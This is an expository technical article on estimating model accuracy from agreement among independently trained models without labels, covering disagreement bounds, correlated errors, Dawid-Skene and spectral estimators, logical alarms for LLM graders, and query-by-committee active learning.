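# Agreement among independent models as a supervision signal

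## What agreement between models can and cannot show

Agreement between models is a way to supervise machine-learning systems when nobody has the correct answers. Someone gives several separately trained models the same question and compares their answers. A match is some evidence that the answer is right, and a mismatch is a sign that at least one model is wrong. The method is older than today's language models. Madani, Pennock and Flake used it in *Co-Validation* (2004) to estimate a classifier's error rate from unlabelled data.

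A label is the correct answer to an example, which a person usually supplies. Training and testing both normally depend on labels. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the model to reduce the mismatch. During testing, accuracy is the share of outputs that equal the label. Neither step works if the question is too hard for the people who would label it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) observe in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that language models are getting harder for humans to supervise as they improve.

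Expert vetting can miss many errors even in problems that specialists can solve. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. In May 2026, a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which maintains the set, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

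*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) separates two difficulties. People who cannot compute a function themselves do not know how to train a model to compute it, and they also cannot easily check whether a trained model does. Research on scalable oversight (the supervision of systems whose work people cannot directly check) generally assumes that a person could still recognise a correct answer after hearing the right arguments, for instance by judging a debate between two AI systems. Comparing the answers of several models does not require such a judge, only that a correct answer exists. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) makes the same assumption, with chess evaluations and forecasts as examples, but it compares one model's answers to related questions rather than several models' answers to the same question.

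### Four uses

An *ensemble*, or committee, is a set of models whose answers to the same inputs are compared or combined. The *agreement rate* of two models is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, and the disagreement rate is one minus this. Agreement among repeated samples from a single model is called self-consistency, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly self-consistent.

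The most direct use of these comparisons is to flag individual answers that are probably wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how low a probability it assigned to the words. They tested this score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. On average it reached an AUROC of 0.73, meaning it ranked a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one 73% of the time (chance is 50%). A score based on the first model's own uncertainty reached 0.59.

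Researchers can also use disagreement to choose which examples get scarce labelling effort. *EvasionBench* (2026), a dataset of company managers' replies on earnings calls, used two language models to label how evasive each reply was. The models disagreed on 3,645 replies (16.1%), and only those went to arbitration by three language models. Two of the three were the original annotators, so the arbitration was only partly independent of the first labels. In other projects, people judge the disputed examples.

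Agreement over a whole dataset can be used to estimate accuracy. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines the intuition that classifiers that agree are more likely to be correct with logical constraints between categories, and reports estimates within a few percent of the true accuracy. Other estimates rely on *calibration*. An ensemble is calibrated if the share of its members that choose an answer matches how often such answers are right, so that answers chosen by 70% of members are right 70% of the time. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) proves that two members of a calibrated ensemble disagree, on average, exactly as often as a single member errs.

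Finally, developers can use agreement to accept an answer as correct or to reward a model for giving it. *EvasionBench* accepted the labels on which both annotators agreed. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a model one point during training when its answer matches the consensus of other models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for training on the true answers and 1.5 for a reward based on self-consistency. The paper gives no variance for these figures and bases its conclusions only on their order.

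When all the models make the same mistake, the harm depends heavily on how their agreement is used. A flagging system misses one error. In certification, the mistake becomes a label, and a model that trains on that label learns to repeat it.

### What a disagreement proves

One result holds however the models came about. Suppose that every question has exactly one right answer, and that models A and B give different answers on a share d of the questions. On each of those questions at least one of the two is wrong, because two different answers cannot both be the right one. Write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the models' error rates. Each disagreement adds at least one error to the combined count, so

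$$e_A + e_B \ge d, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{e_A + e_B}{2} \ge \frac{d}{2}.$$

Two models that differ on 30% of questions have an average error of at least 15%. Calculating this bound requires no labels, and it holds whether or not the models share training data, a developer or a common ancestor.

Disagreement can also reveal that at least one model falls short of a required accuracy. Suppose an operator requires every model to be at least 90% accurate. Two models that disagree on more than 20% of questions cannot both meet the requirement, since their error rates must add up to more than 20%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops alarms based on this reasoning for language models that grade other models, and stresses that they produce no false positives. When an alarm goes off, at least one grader falls short, but the alarm does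 not identify which one.

Even coarse records can set off such an alarm. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel takes 25 pairs of chatbot answers from the benchmark MT-Bench. Two graders, GPT-4 and the benchmark's human builders, had marked each pair as a win for one side, a win for the other, or a tie. GPT-4 gave 3 ties and the humans 10. Each grader's totals for the three marks, without the verdicts on individual pairs, are enough to show that no answer key would let both graders exceed about 46% accuracy on every mark.

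The argument also applies to answer keys, since a key is one more list of answers. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 four-option questions about images. On 134 questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and the key had a different one. If each question has one right answer, then in each of these cases the key, the models' shared answer, or both must be wrong. The paper calls these questions candidates for human review and leaves reviewers to decide whether the key is wrong.

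Disagreement proves that someone is wrong only when the question has one right answer. Human experts who compared chatbot answers for MT-Bench agreed with one another about 80% of the time. If every comparison has a correct verdict, then the experts err on at least 10% of them on average. But one answer may be better for a beginner and the other for a specialist, so two experts can differ without either being mistaken. Formatting can also create disagreement where there is no error, since a program that compares text will count "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers unless it is written to treat them as equal.

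### Why agreement gives no matching guarantee

A high disagreement rate between models sets a lower bound on their error, but a low rate does not set an upper bound. Two copies of one model agree on everything, whatever their accuracy. Madani and colleagues describe a learning algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs the same answer. Its disagreement rate is zero, and its error rate depends entirely on how often that answer is right.

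A little bookkeeping shows where the missing errors go. Call an input on which two models give the same wrong answer a *shared error*, and let s be the share of such inputs. Let t be the share on which both models are wrong but give different answers. A question with one wrong model adds one error to the combined count, and a question with two wrong models adds two, so

$$\frac{e_A + e_B}{2} = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{t}{2} + s.$$

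We can measure the disagreement rate, d, without labels, but it doesn't count the shared errors, s. Two models that disagree on 2% of questions might have an average error of 1% if they are both right on the rest, or 99% if they give the same wrong answer to each of the rest.

Stronger assumptions narrow the range less than one might hope. Madani and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions and two classifiers that come from the same algorithm but from independently drawn training sets. Let $e_x$ be the probability that a classifier from this algorithm gets input x wrong. Two such classifiers disagree on x with probability $2e_x(1-e_x)$, because one must be right and the other wrong, in either order. Averaging over inputs gives

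$$\frac{d}{2} = e - \mathbb{E}[e_x^2],$$

where e is the average error. An input that the algorithm gets wrong half the time produces plenty of disagreement. An input that it gets wrong every time produces none, although it contributes fully to the error. For a disagreement rate of 30%, the resulting bounds place the error somewhere between 18% and 82%. The floor has risen from 15%, and the ceiling is useless, as Madani and colleagues themselves remark of upper bounds above one half.

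### Two models at 80%

Agreement alone proves nothing about accuracy, but it can be strong evidence of it, depending on how *correlated* the models' errors are. Errors are correlated when they fall on the same inputs more often than chance would produce given each model's error rate. The definition includes chance because accurate models often agree even when their errors are independent. Goel and colleagues point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions, compared with 25% for two independent models with 50% accuracy.

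Take two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Suppose first that their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions, and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option a third of the time, or on 1.3% of all questions. They therefore agree on 65.3% of questions, and the agreed answer is right on 64/65.3, or about 98%, of those.

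If both models are still 80% accurate but are wrong together more often, on 12% of questions, then each is wrong alone on another 8% and both are right on 72%. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, they agree on a wrong answer for 0.6 × 12 = 7.2% of questions. They therefore agree on 79.2% of questions, and the agreed answer is right in 72 / 79.2, or about 91%, of those cases.

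| Share of questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Exactly one right | 32.0% | 16.0% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Agreement rate | 65.3% | 79.2% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 98.0% | 90.9% |

The drop from 98% to 91% means that an agreed answer is wrong about one time in eleven instead of one time in fifty. Without a second model, the odds that the first model's answer is right are 4 to 1. Agreement from a second model raises them to 48 to 1 if the two models are independent, but only to 10 to 1 if they are correlated.

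The correlated pair also agrees more often, 79% of the time against 65%. A supervisor without labels sees only the agreement rate, and would naturally prefer the worse pair. If the supervisor assumed that the errors were independent and the two models equally accurate, an agreement rate of 79.2% would imply that each model is about 89% accurate and that the agreed answers are over 99% accurate. Both figures are too high, and collecting more unlabelled questions would only make the supervisor more confident in them.

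The 12% in this example is illustrative, but the 60% was measured. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of 71 language models on four-option questions and found that when both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. The remaining questions are whether real models come closer to 98% or 91%, and whether anyone can tell without the missing labels.

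## Recovering accuracy from agreement rates when errors are independent

If several models make their errors independently, a supervisor can work out each one's accuracy from their agreement rates, with almost no labels. The formal condition is *conditional independence*, which means that once the true answer to a question is known, one model's answer gives no further information about another's.

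### The Condorcet jury theorem

The oldest result of this kind is about voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a jury whose n members each reach the right verdict with probability p, independently of one another. If n is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly k jurors are right, and the sum runs over every k that makes a majority. As the jury grows, $P_n$ rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below it.

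If three jurors are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A majority of five such jurors is right 83.7% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 92.2% of the time. Adding jurors helps less when their errors are correlated. The *effective number of votes* of a correlated group is the number of independent jurors who would carry as much information.

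The theorem takes p as given, but a supervisor without labels doesn't know p. It also assumes that all jurors are equally accurate. If three independent models have accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, their majority vote is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the best model alone. To decide which votes should count for more, the supervisor needs to know how accurate each model is.

### Three agreement rates give three accuracies

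Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, half of them yes, and that each model is as accurate on the yes questions as on the no questions. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_i$ and $p_j$ and their errors are independent, their agreement rate is

$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

It helps to rescale accuracy as $c = 2p - 1$, which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Substituting $p = (1+c)/2$ gives

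$$a_{ij} = \frac{(1+c_i)(1+c_j) + (1-c_i)(1-c_j)}{4} = \frac{1 + c_i c_j}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 2a_{ij} - 1 = c_i c_j.$$

One pair of models therefore reveals only a product. An agreement rate of 74% means that $c_1 c_2 = 0.48$, which fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 98% and 75%. A third model settles the matter, because three pairs give three products:

$$c_1^2 = \frac{(c_1c_2)(c_1c_3)}{c_2c_3} = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

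Suppose the supervisor doesn't know any of the correct answers but observes agreement rates of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62 for the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. The products $c_1c_2$, $c_1c_3$ and $c_2c_3$ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives $c_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so $c_1 = 0.8$ and the first model is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives $c_2 = 0.6$ and $c_3 = 0.4$, or accuracies of 80% and 70%.

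The supervisor only has estimates of the agreement rates. On 1,000 questions, a rate of 0.62 has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the third pair happened to agree on 60.5% instead of 62%, the formula would estimate the first model's accuracy at 93%. The problem gets worse when the other two models are close to guessing, because the formula for $c_1$ divides by $c_2c_3$, which is zero if either of them is no better than a coin flip.

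### The mirror solution

The formula gives only $c_1^2$, which is 0.64 here, so $c_1$ could be 0.8 or −0.8. All three products are positive, so the three values must have the same sign, but it could be negative. The agreement rates above therefore fit models with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% exactly as well as models with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Three good models trained on an answer key with yes and no swapped would have the lower accuracies.

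The usual solution is to assume that most of the models beat chance. The word "most" matters when one model usually disagrees with the others. Suppose the first model agrees with the second on 26% of questions and with the third on 34%, while the second and third agree on 62%. Either the first model is right 10% of the time and the others 80% and 70%, or the first is right 90% of the time and the others 20% and 30%. The assumption rules out the second possibility. But if the questions test a misconception that most of the models have picked up, the second possibility is the correct one, and more unlabelled questions won't fix the mistake.

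Resolving the ambiguity takes few labels, though. If the first model is either 90% or 10% accurate, one correct answer to a labelled question favours the higher figure by 9 to 1. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, point out that if one model is either always right or always wrong, checking its answer to a single question settles the accuracies of the whole group.

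### When models lean towards one answer

The derivation assumed that each model is equally accurate on both kinds of question. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues criticize an earlier formula by Platanios and colleagues for making the same assumption, and their own data show how much it can matter. Three language models, GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral Large and Claude Haiku, marked 281 answers to arithmetic problems as correct or incorrect. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 234 of the answers, while Mistral Large rejected 27.

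The three pairs agreed on 47%, 59% and 26% of the answers. From these rates, the formula gives GPT-4 Turbo an accuracy of 112%. Its true accuracy was 83%, with 89% on wrong answers and 48% on right ones. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large disagreed so often largely because GPT-4 Turbo tended to reject answers and Mistral Large tended to accept them, but the formula treats all disagreement as a sign of inaccuracy.

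Philip Dawid and Allan Skene had allowed for such leanings in 1979, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, where the observers were doctors reviewing medical charts. In their model, every observer has a table with the probability of each answer for each possible truth. A doctor might recognise 95% of healthy patients but only 60% of sick ones. The tables and the true answers are both unknown, and the *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm estimates them in turn:

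1. Start with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as an answer key, and estimate each observer's table and the overall frequency of each answer.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to every question, multiplying the observers' probabilities together as conditional independence allows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

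Step 3 gives each possible answer a probability instead of picking one. Suppose the current tables put the accuracies of the three models from the worked example at 90%, 80% and 70%, and that yes and no are equally common. If the first model answers yes and the other two answer no, the odds of yes are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or about 0.96 to 1. In the next round, the question counts as 49% of a yes question and 51% of a no question.

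The algorithm improves its fit to the observed votes at each round, but it may stop at a local optimum. The starting guess also tends to determine which of the two mirror solutions it reaches, and starting from the majority vote assumes that most observers beat chance. *Who can we trust?* (2026) presents a related model for ranking texts from pairwise comparisons by language-model judges. The model estimates the ranking and each judge's reliability together, and consistently does better than averaging the judges' preferences.

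### The spectral method

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoid the risk of a poor stopping point by extending the three-model algebra. Write each yes as +1 and each no as −1, and let $\mu_i$ be model i's average answer. The covariance of two models' answers is

$$r_{ij} = (2a_{ij} - 1) - \mu_i\mu_j.$$

The subtraction removes whatever agreement or disagreement comes from the models' leanings towards yes or no. If errors are conditionally independent, each covariance is again a product, $r_{ij} = v_iv_j$, with

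$$v_i = \sqrt{1-b^2}\,(2\pi_i - 1).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the model's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on yes questions and on no questions, and b is the share of yes questions minus the share of no questions. When the two shares are equal, b is zero and $v_i$ equals $c_i$.

With ten models there are 45 covariances and only ten unknown values of v, so the supervisor can look for the values that best fit all the covariances. The method is called spectral because the products form a matrix in which every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers, and the matrix's main eigenvector gives v. Pairs of models alone do not determine b, so Jaffe and colleagues get it from the joint covariance of triples, which depends on b in a different way. They can then calculate each model's accuracy separately for yes questions and no questions. They prove that the errors of these estimates shrink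 in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many questions halve the error.

For questions with more than two options, a supervisor can apply the method to one option at a time, treating all the others as "no". This recovers how often each option is correct and how often each model chooses it when it is correct. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the pairwise statistics are in general not enough to recover which wrong options a model chooses.

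Their main test on real data measured how well the estimated accuracies worked as voting weights, rather than how close they were to the true accuracies. Ten classifiers, each trained on its own 200 examples, sorted 19,000 telescope records into gamma rays and background. A vote weighted by the estimated accuracies was clearly better than a simple majority, and about two percentage points better than an earlier spectral method. The estimates were therefore good enough to weight votes even though the classifiers' errors were not fully independent, but estimates can be good enough for this and still be some way off.

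This method also fails on the three arithmetic graders. Their covariances are about −0.03, 0.16 and 0.05. The product of the three should be $v_1^2v_2^2v_3^2$, which cannot be negative, but here it is negative because one covariance is. Mistral Large accepted almost everything and had a balanced accuracy of only 54%, so its covariances with the other graders should be close to zero, where a little sampling noise or a few shared errors can change the sign. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues regard impossible results as useful because they show the supervisor that the independence assumption has failed on that test.

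### Agreement rates and logical constraints

Platanios and colleagues tried to loosen the independence assumption in 2014. On yes-or-no questions two wrong answers always match, so the error count from the previous section reduces to

$$a_{ij} = 1 - e_i - e_j + 2e_{ij},$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the two models' error rates and $e_{ij}$ is their share of shared errors. Every pair therefore brings a new unknown, $e_{ij}$, along with its equation. The method chooses the solution that reproduces the observed agreement rates while keeping the errors as close to independent as possible. It can tolerate some correlation, but when heavily correlated errors and nearly independent ones fit equally well, it will report the latter.

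Extra knowledge about the answers can replace part of the assumption. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to NELL, a program that learns to sort noun phrases into categories such as city, animal and fish. A phrase that names a city cannot also name an animal, and every fish is an animal. If one classifier calls a phrase a city and another calls it an animal, at least one is wrong, even though they answer different questions. The method expresses such rules as equations with truth values between 0 and 1, then looks for the error rates and true answers that violate them least.

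The constraints can also help with the mirror problem, because reversing every answer would cause a phrase labeled neither a fish nor a bird to be labeled both, which would violate the constraints.

The table shows the paper's measure of the gap between estimated and true error rates on four data sets. Lower values are better. Only the first two data sets have logical constraints.

| Method | NELL, 7 categories | NELL, 11 categories | NELL, no constraints | Brain scans |
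|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote as answer key | 0.238 | 0.303 | 0.0047 | 0.057 |
| Agreement rates of pairs | 0.261 | 0.350 | 0.0263 | 0.087 |
| Dawid-Skene | not reported | not reported | 0.0708 | 0.044 |
| Logical rules | 0.152 | 0.180 | 0.0037 | 0.038 |

Platanios and colleagues define the measure as a sum over classifiers, so 0.152 for the six classifiers in the first column would mean that the estimates are off by an average of about 2.5 percentage points per classifier. The logical rules help most where there are constraints to use. Less encouragingly, treating the majority vote as an answer key beat the pairwise agreement rates on all four data sets, and beat Dawid-Skene by a wide margin on one of the two where both were tested.

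### Two models, or no independence at all

The Hui-Walter method from epidemiology estimates the accuracy of two medical tests when no perfect test exists. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) applies it to classifiers. With two models and two populations, there are six unknowns: each model's false positive and false negative rates, and each population's share of positive cases. The models' joint answers give three independent frequencies in each population, and so six equations. Two models are then enough, provided that the share of positive cases differs between the populations and each model's error rates are the same in both. The second condition is doubtful if one population is unlike the data the models trained on. The equations also still leave a choice of sign, because swapping the positive and negative classes gives a second solution.

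Corrada-Emmanuel's logical alarms do not estimate accuracy, but they need no independence assumption. Suppose an operator requires each of the arithmetic graders to be more than 50% accurate on the wrong answers and more than 50% accurate on the right ones. Mistral Large rejected 27 answers, so it can meet the requirement only if fewer than 54 of the 281 answers were wrong. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 47, so it can meet the requirement only if fewer than 94 were right, which means that more than 187 were wrong. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one grader fails the requirement.

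Mistral Large recognised only 11% of the wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo only 48% of the right ones. The alarm goes off only if the graders' totals differ enough to rule out every possible answer key. Corrada-Emmanuel shows that comparing the graders question by question can catch cases that the totals miss, such as two graders that have identical totals but never give the same answer the same mark.

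### When two of the three models share errors

The three models from earlier have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. If their errors are independent, the first two are both wrong on 2% of the questions. Suppose they are instead both wrong on 5%, with their accuracies unchanged and the third model still independent of both. By the identity above, the agreement rate of the first two models rises from 0.74 to 1 − 0.10 − 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.80. The rates for the other two pairs stay at 0.66 and 0.62.

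A supervisor who still assumes independence now calculates $c_1^2 = 0.60 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.80$, and similarly for the others.

| Model | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The estimates overstate the accuracy of the two models that share errors and understate the accuracy of the independent one. Model 1's apparent error rate is roughly half its true rate. If the supervisor weights votes by these estimates, models 2 and 3 can no longer outvote model 1 when they agree against it, as they narrowly could with weights based on the true accuracies. The combined answer is then always model 1's, and the independent model has no influence.

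The three agreement rates alone cannot reveal shared errors, because three equations with three unknowns fit perfectly. A fourth model makes a test possible. If the errors are independent, $(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{34}-1)$ and $(2a_{13}-1)(2a_{24}-1)$ must be equal, since both are $c_1c_2c_3c_4$. Adding an independent model that is 75% accurate makes the first expression 0.120 and the second 0.096. The mismatch shows that some pair shares errors, but not whether that pair is 1 and 2 or 3 and 4.

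This test works because some pairs of models share more errors than others. Suppose instead that four models are each 80% accurate, that all four fail on the same 10% of questions, and that their errors on the rest are independent. Every pair then agrees on 82.2% of the questions, so the products match and the test doesn't detect the shared errors. The formula gives every model an accuracy of 90%. A supervisor could also count how often the votes split four to none, three to one or two to two, but it would take thousands of questions to detect the problem this way, because these shares differ by at most 0.7 percentage points from those of four independent models with 90% accuracy.

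With 100 labelled questions, the supervisor would expect about 80 right answers from each model instead of 90, and could begin to see the problem. Labels can also be more useful when combined with unlabelled data. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, note that the independence assumption behind Dawid-Skene does not naturally fit sets of classifiers, because their predictions are likely to be correlated. Their method models all the classifiers' scores jointly instead of multiplying separate probabilities. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, it estimated accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average across five tasks, compared with 3.4 for the next-best method. Using the 20 labels alone gave an error 5.6 times as large as the method's. With 100 labels, that ratio fell to 1.6.

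## Using a committee's disagreement to choose what to label

A supervisor who can label only 100 questions has to choose which ones. A random sample represents the whole dataset fairly, but many of the labels will only confirm what the models have already learned. In *active learning*, the learning algorithm tries to choose the examples whose labels will improve it most, and a person labels them. This suits tasks such as speech recognition, where recordings are plentiful and the main constraint is the person's time.

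### Query by committee

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, proposed asking about the examples on which a committee disagrees. Their method is for yes-or-no labels. It works with a set of hypotheses, which are candidate rules for assigning labels, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw several hypotheses at random from all those that fit every label so far.
2. Look through unlabelled inputs until one splits this committee evenly.
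3. Ask a person for that input's label.
4. Discard every hypothesis that gave the other answer, and draw a new committee from the rest.

An even split is best because the label then eliminates about half of the remaining hypotheses whichever way it comes out. If a share F of them answers yes, the label is expected to supply

$$H(F) = -F\log_2 F - (1-F)\log_2(1-F)$$

bits of information. That is 1 bit when F is one half, 0.08 bits when 99% of the hypotheses agree, and nothing when they all do.

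Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is yes for inputs at or above 0.37, a threshold the learner doesn't know. The learner draws two candidate thresholds, 0.25 and 0.70. They give the same answer for every input outside that range, so the learner skips those inputs and requests a label when it reaches 0.60, where the candidates disagree. The label is yes, so the true threshold can't be above 0.60. The learner then draws 0.10 and 0.45, which disagree on the input 0.30. That label is no, so after two labels only thresholds between 0.30 and 0.60 remain.

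If the remaining range has length V, a threshold drawn at random from it gives the wrong answer on V/3 of inputs on average. After P randomly chosen labels, the expected length is 2/(P + 2), so the expected error is 2/(3(P + 2)). A learner that always asks about the midpoint halves the range with each label, so its expected error is $2^{-P}/3$. A committee of two rarely asks about the exact midpoint, but each label still shrinks the range to 60% of its length on average, for an expected error of $0.6^P/3$.

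| Expected error | Random labels | Committee of two | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 665 | 12 | 9 |
| 0.01% | 6,665 | 16 | 12 |

The committee needs many unlabelled inputs to do this. Two thresholds drawn from the range disagree on V/3 of inputs on average, which is also their expected error. At an error of 1%, the learner therefore has to look through about 100 inputs to find one worth labelling.

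A committee may also start to save labels only after many examples have been labeled. Seung and colleagues simulated perceptrons, which sort inputs into two classes with a flat boundary. Choosing examples with a committee of two gave almost the same error as choosing them at random until the number of labels exceeded roughly the number of input dimensions.

### When the savings are guaranteed

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, proved that a committee of two can reach an error of ε with a number of labels that grows only as log(1/ε). The total information in the labels of m random inputs grows only as d log m, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of hypotheses is. If every label the learner requests supplies at least g bits, it can request at most about (d/g) log m labels from those m inputs. It must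 therefore skip longer and longer runs of inputs on which the committee agrees, and these are unlikely unless the error is small.

The theorem assumes that every label is correct and that some hypothesis in the set is right on every input. The learner must know each hypothesis's prior probability of being right, at least to within a constant factor, and be able to sample at random from the hypotheses that still fit the labels. The minimum of g bits per label also has to be proved for each kind of problem. Freund and colleagues proved it for perceptrons when the inputs and the prior are close to uniform.

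Choosing the most informative label is not enough to guarantee low error. Freund and colleagues give the example of two equally common kinds of input, each with its own unknown threshold. A learner could always query the midpoint of the first threshold's remaining range and gain a full bit from each answer. But it would learn nothing about the second threshold, and its error would never fall below one sixth. Query by committee avoids this because it draws inputs at random before filtering them. As the first threshold becomes clear, the committee disagrees mostly on inputs of the second kind.

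### Measuring how much a committee disagrees

When a committee has more than two members, or its members give probabilities, the learner needs a score to rank inputs by disagreement. Two of the three common scores are vote entropy, which *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) credits to Dagan and Engelson (1995), and a score based on divergence, which it credits to McCallum and Nigam (1998).

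*Vote entropy* counts only each member's preferred answer. If a share $v_y$ of the members votes for answer $y$, the score is $-\sum_y v_y \log_2 v_y$.

*Mean divergence from the consensus* uses the full probabilities. If member m gives answer y the probability $p_m(y)$, and $\bar p(y)$ is the average over all M members, the score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_y p_m(y)\log_2\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)}.$$

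*Mutual information*, the criterion known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), starts with the uncertainty of the average and subtracts the average uncertainty of the members:

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m).$$

Expanding the logarithm shows that the last two scores are equal when every member has the same weight. Both measure how much the label is expected to reveal about which member to trust. Vote entropy can give a very different ranking, as an example with four members and four yes-or-no questions shows. All scores are in bits.

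| Probabilities of yes | Vote | Vote entropy | Entropy of the average | Divergence or mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51%, 51%, 49%, 49% | 2–2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |
| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 2–2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 51%, 51%, 51%, 51% | 4–0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99%, 99%, 55%, 55% | 4–0 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.24 |

The first two questions have the same vote entropy, and the committee's average prediction is equally uncertain about both. On the first question, every member is unsure, so a label of yes favours the first pair of members over the second by only 51 to 49. On the second, the members are confident but disagree, and the same label favours the first pair by 99 to 1. If the first question is a toss-up that even experts answer inconsistently, a learner that ranks by vote entropy will keep requesting labels that teach it almost nothing. In the last row, vote entropy misses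 a real difference because all four members lean the same way.

If every member assigns all its probability to one answer, the subtracted term is zero and all three scores equal H(F), the measure from the original method.

### Wrong labels and wrong models

Suppose the person labelling 0.60 in the threshold example answers no by mistake. The learner discards every threshold up to 0.60, including the right one. It then asks only about inputs above 0.60, gets yes every time, and settles at 0.60, which misclassifies 23% of inputs. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) point out in *Agnostic Active Learning* that such mistakes are especially likely here, because the most informative examples typically also have the noisiest labels.

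The same thing can happen with correct labels if no hypothesis fits them all. Suppose the answer is yes above 0.37 except in a small pocket between 0.55 and 0.60, where it is no. The best threshold is still 0.37, with an error of 5%. If the learner asks about 0.58, the correct answer eliminates 0.37. The learner again ends up at 0.60, where its error is 18%. A random sample would have contained enough inputs from 0.37 to 0.55 to outweigh those from the pocket.

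Balcan and colleagues fixed this in an algorithm called A² (for "agnostic active"). It builds on the selective sampling method in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994). That method selects an input for labeling whenever any two remaining hypotheses disagree on it. These inputs form the *disagreement region*. If one of the hypotheses is perfect, the region contains every mistake that any remaining hypothesis can make.

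A² also takes its labels from the disagreement region, but it never discards a hypothesis because of a single label. It labels a random sample from the region, calculates upper and lower confidence limits for each hypothesis's error rate there, and discards a hypothesis only if its lower limit is above another hypothesis's upper limit. Once the region has shrunk by half, A² takes a new sample from what is left. The remaining hypotheses all make the same number of errors outside the region, so ignoring those inputs doesn't change which hypothesis is best.

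### The disagreement coefficient

How much this saves depends on how fast the region shrinks. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, analyses this with the *disagreement coefficient*. Take a hypothesis h, usually the best one, and collect every hypothesis that differs from it on at most a share r of inputs. Let D(r) be the share of inputs on which at least two members of this collection disagree. The coefficient is the largest value of the ratio:

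$$\theta = \sup_{r>0} \frac{D(r)}{r}.$$

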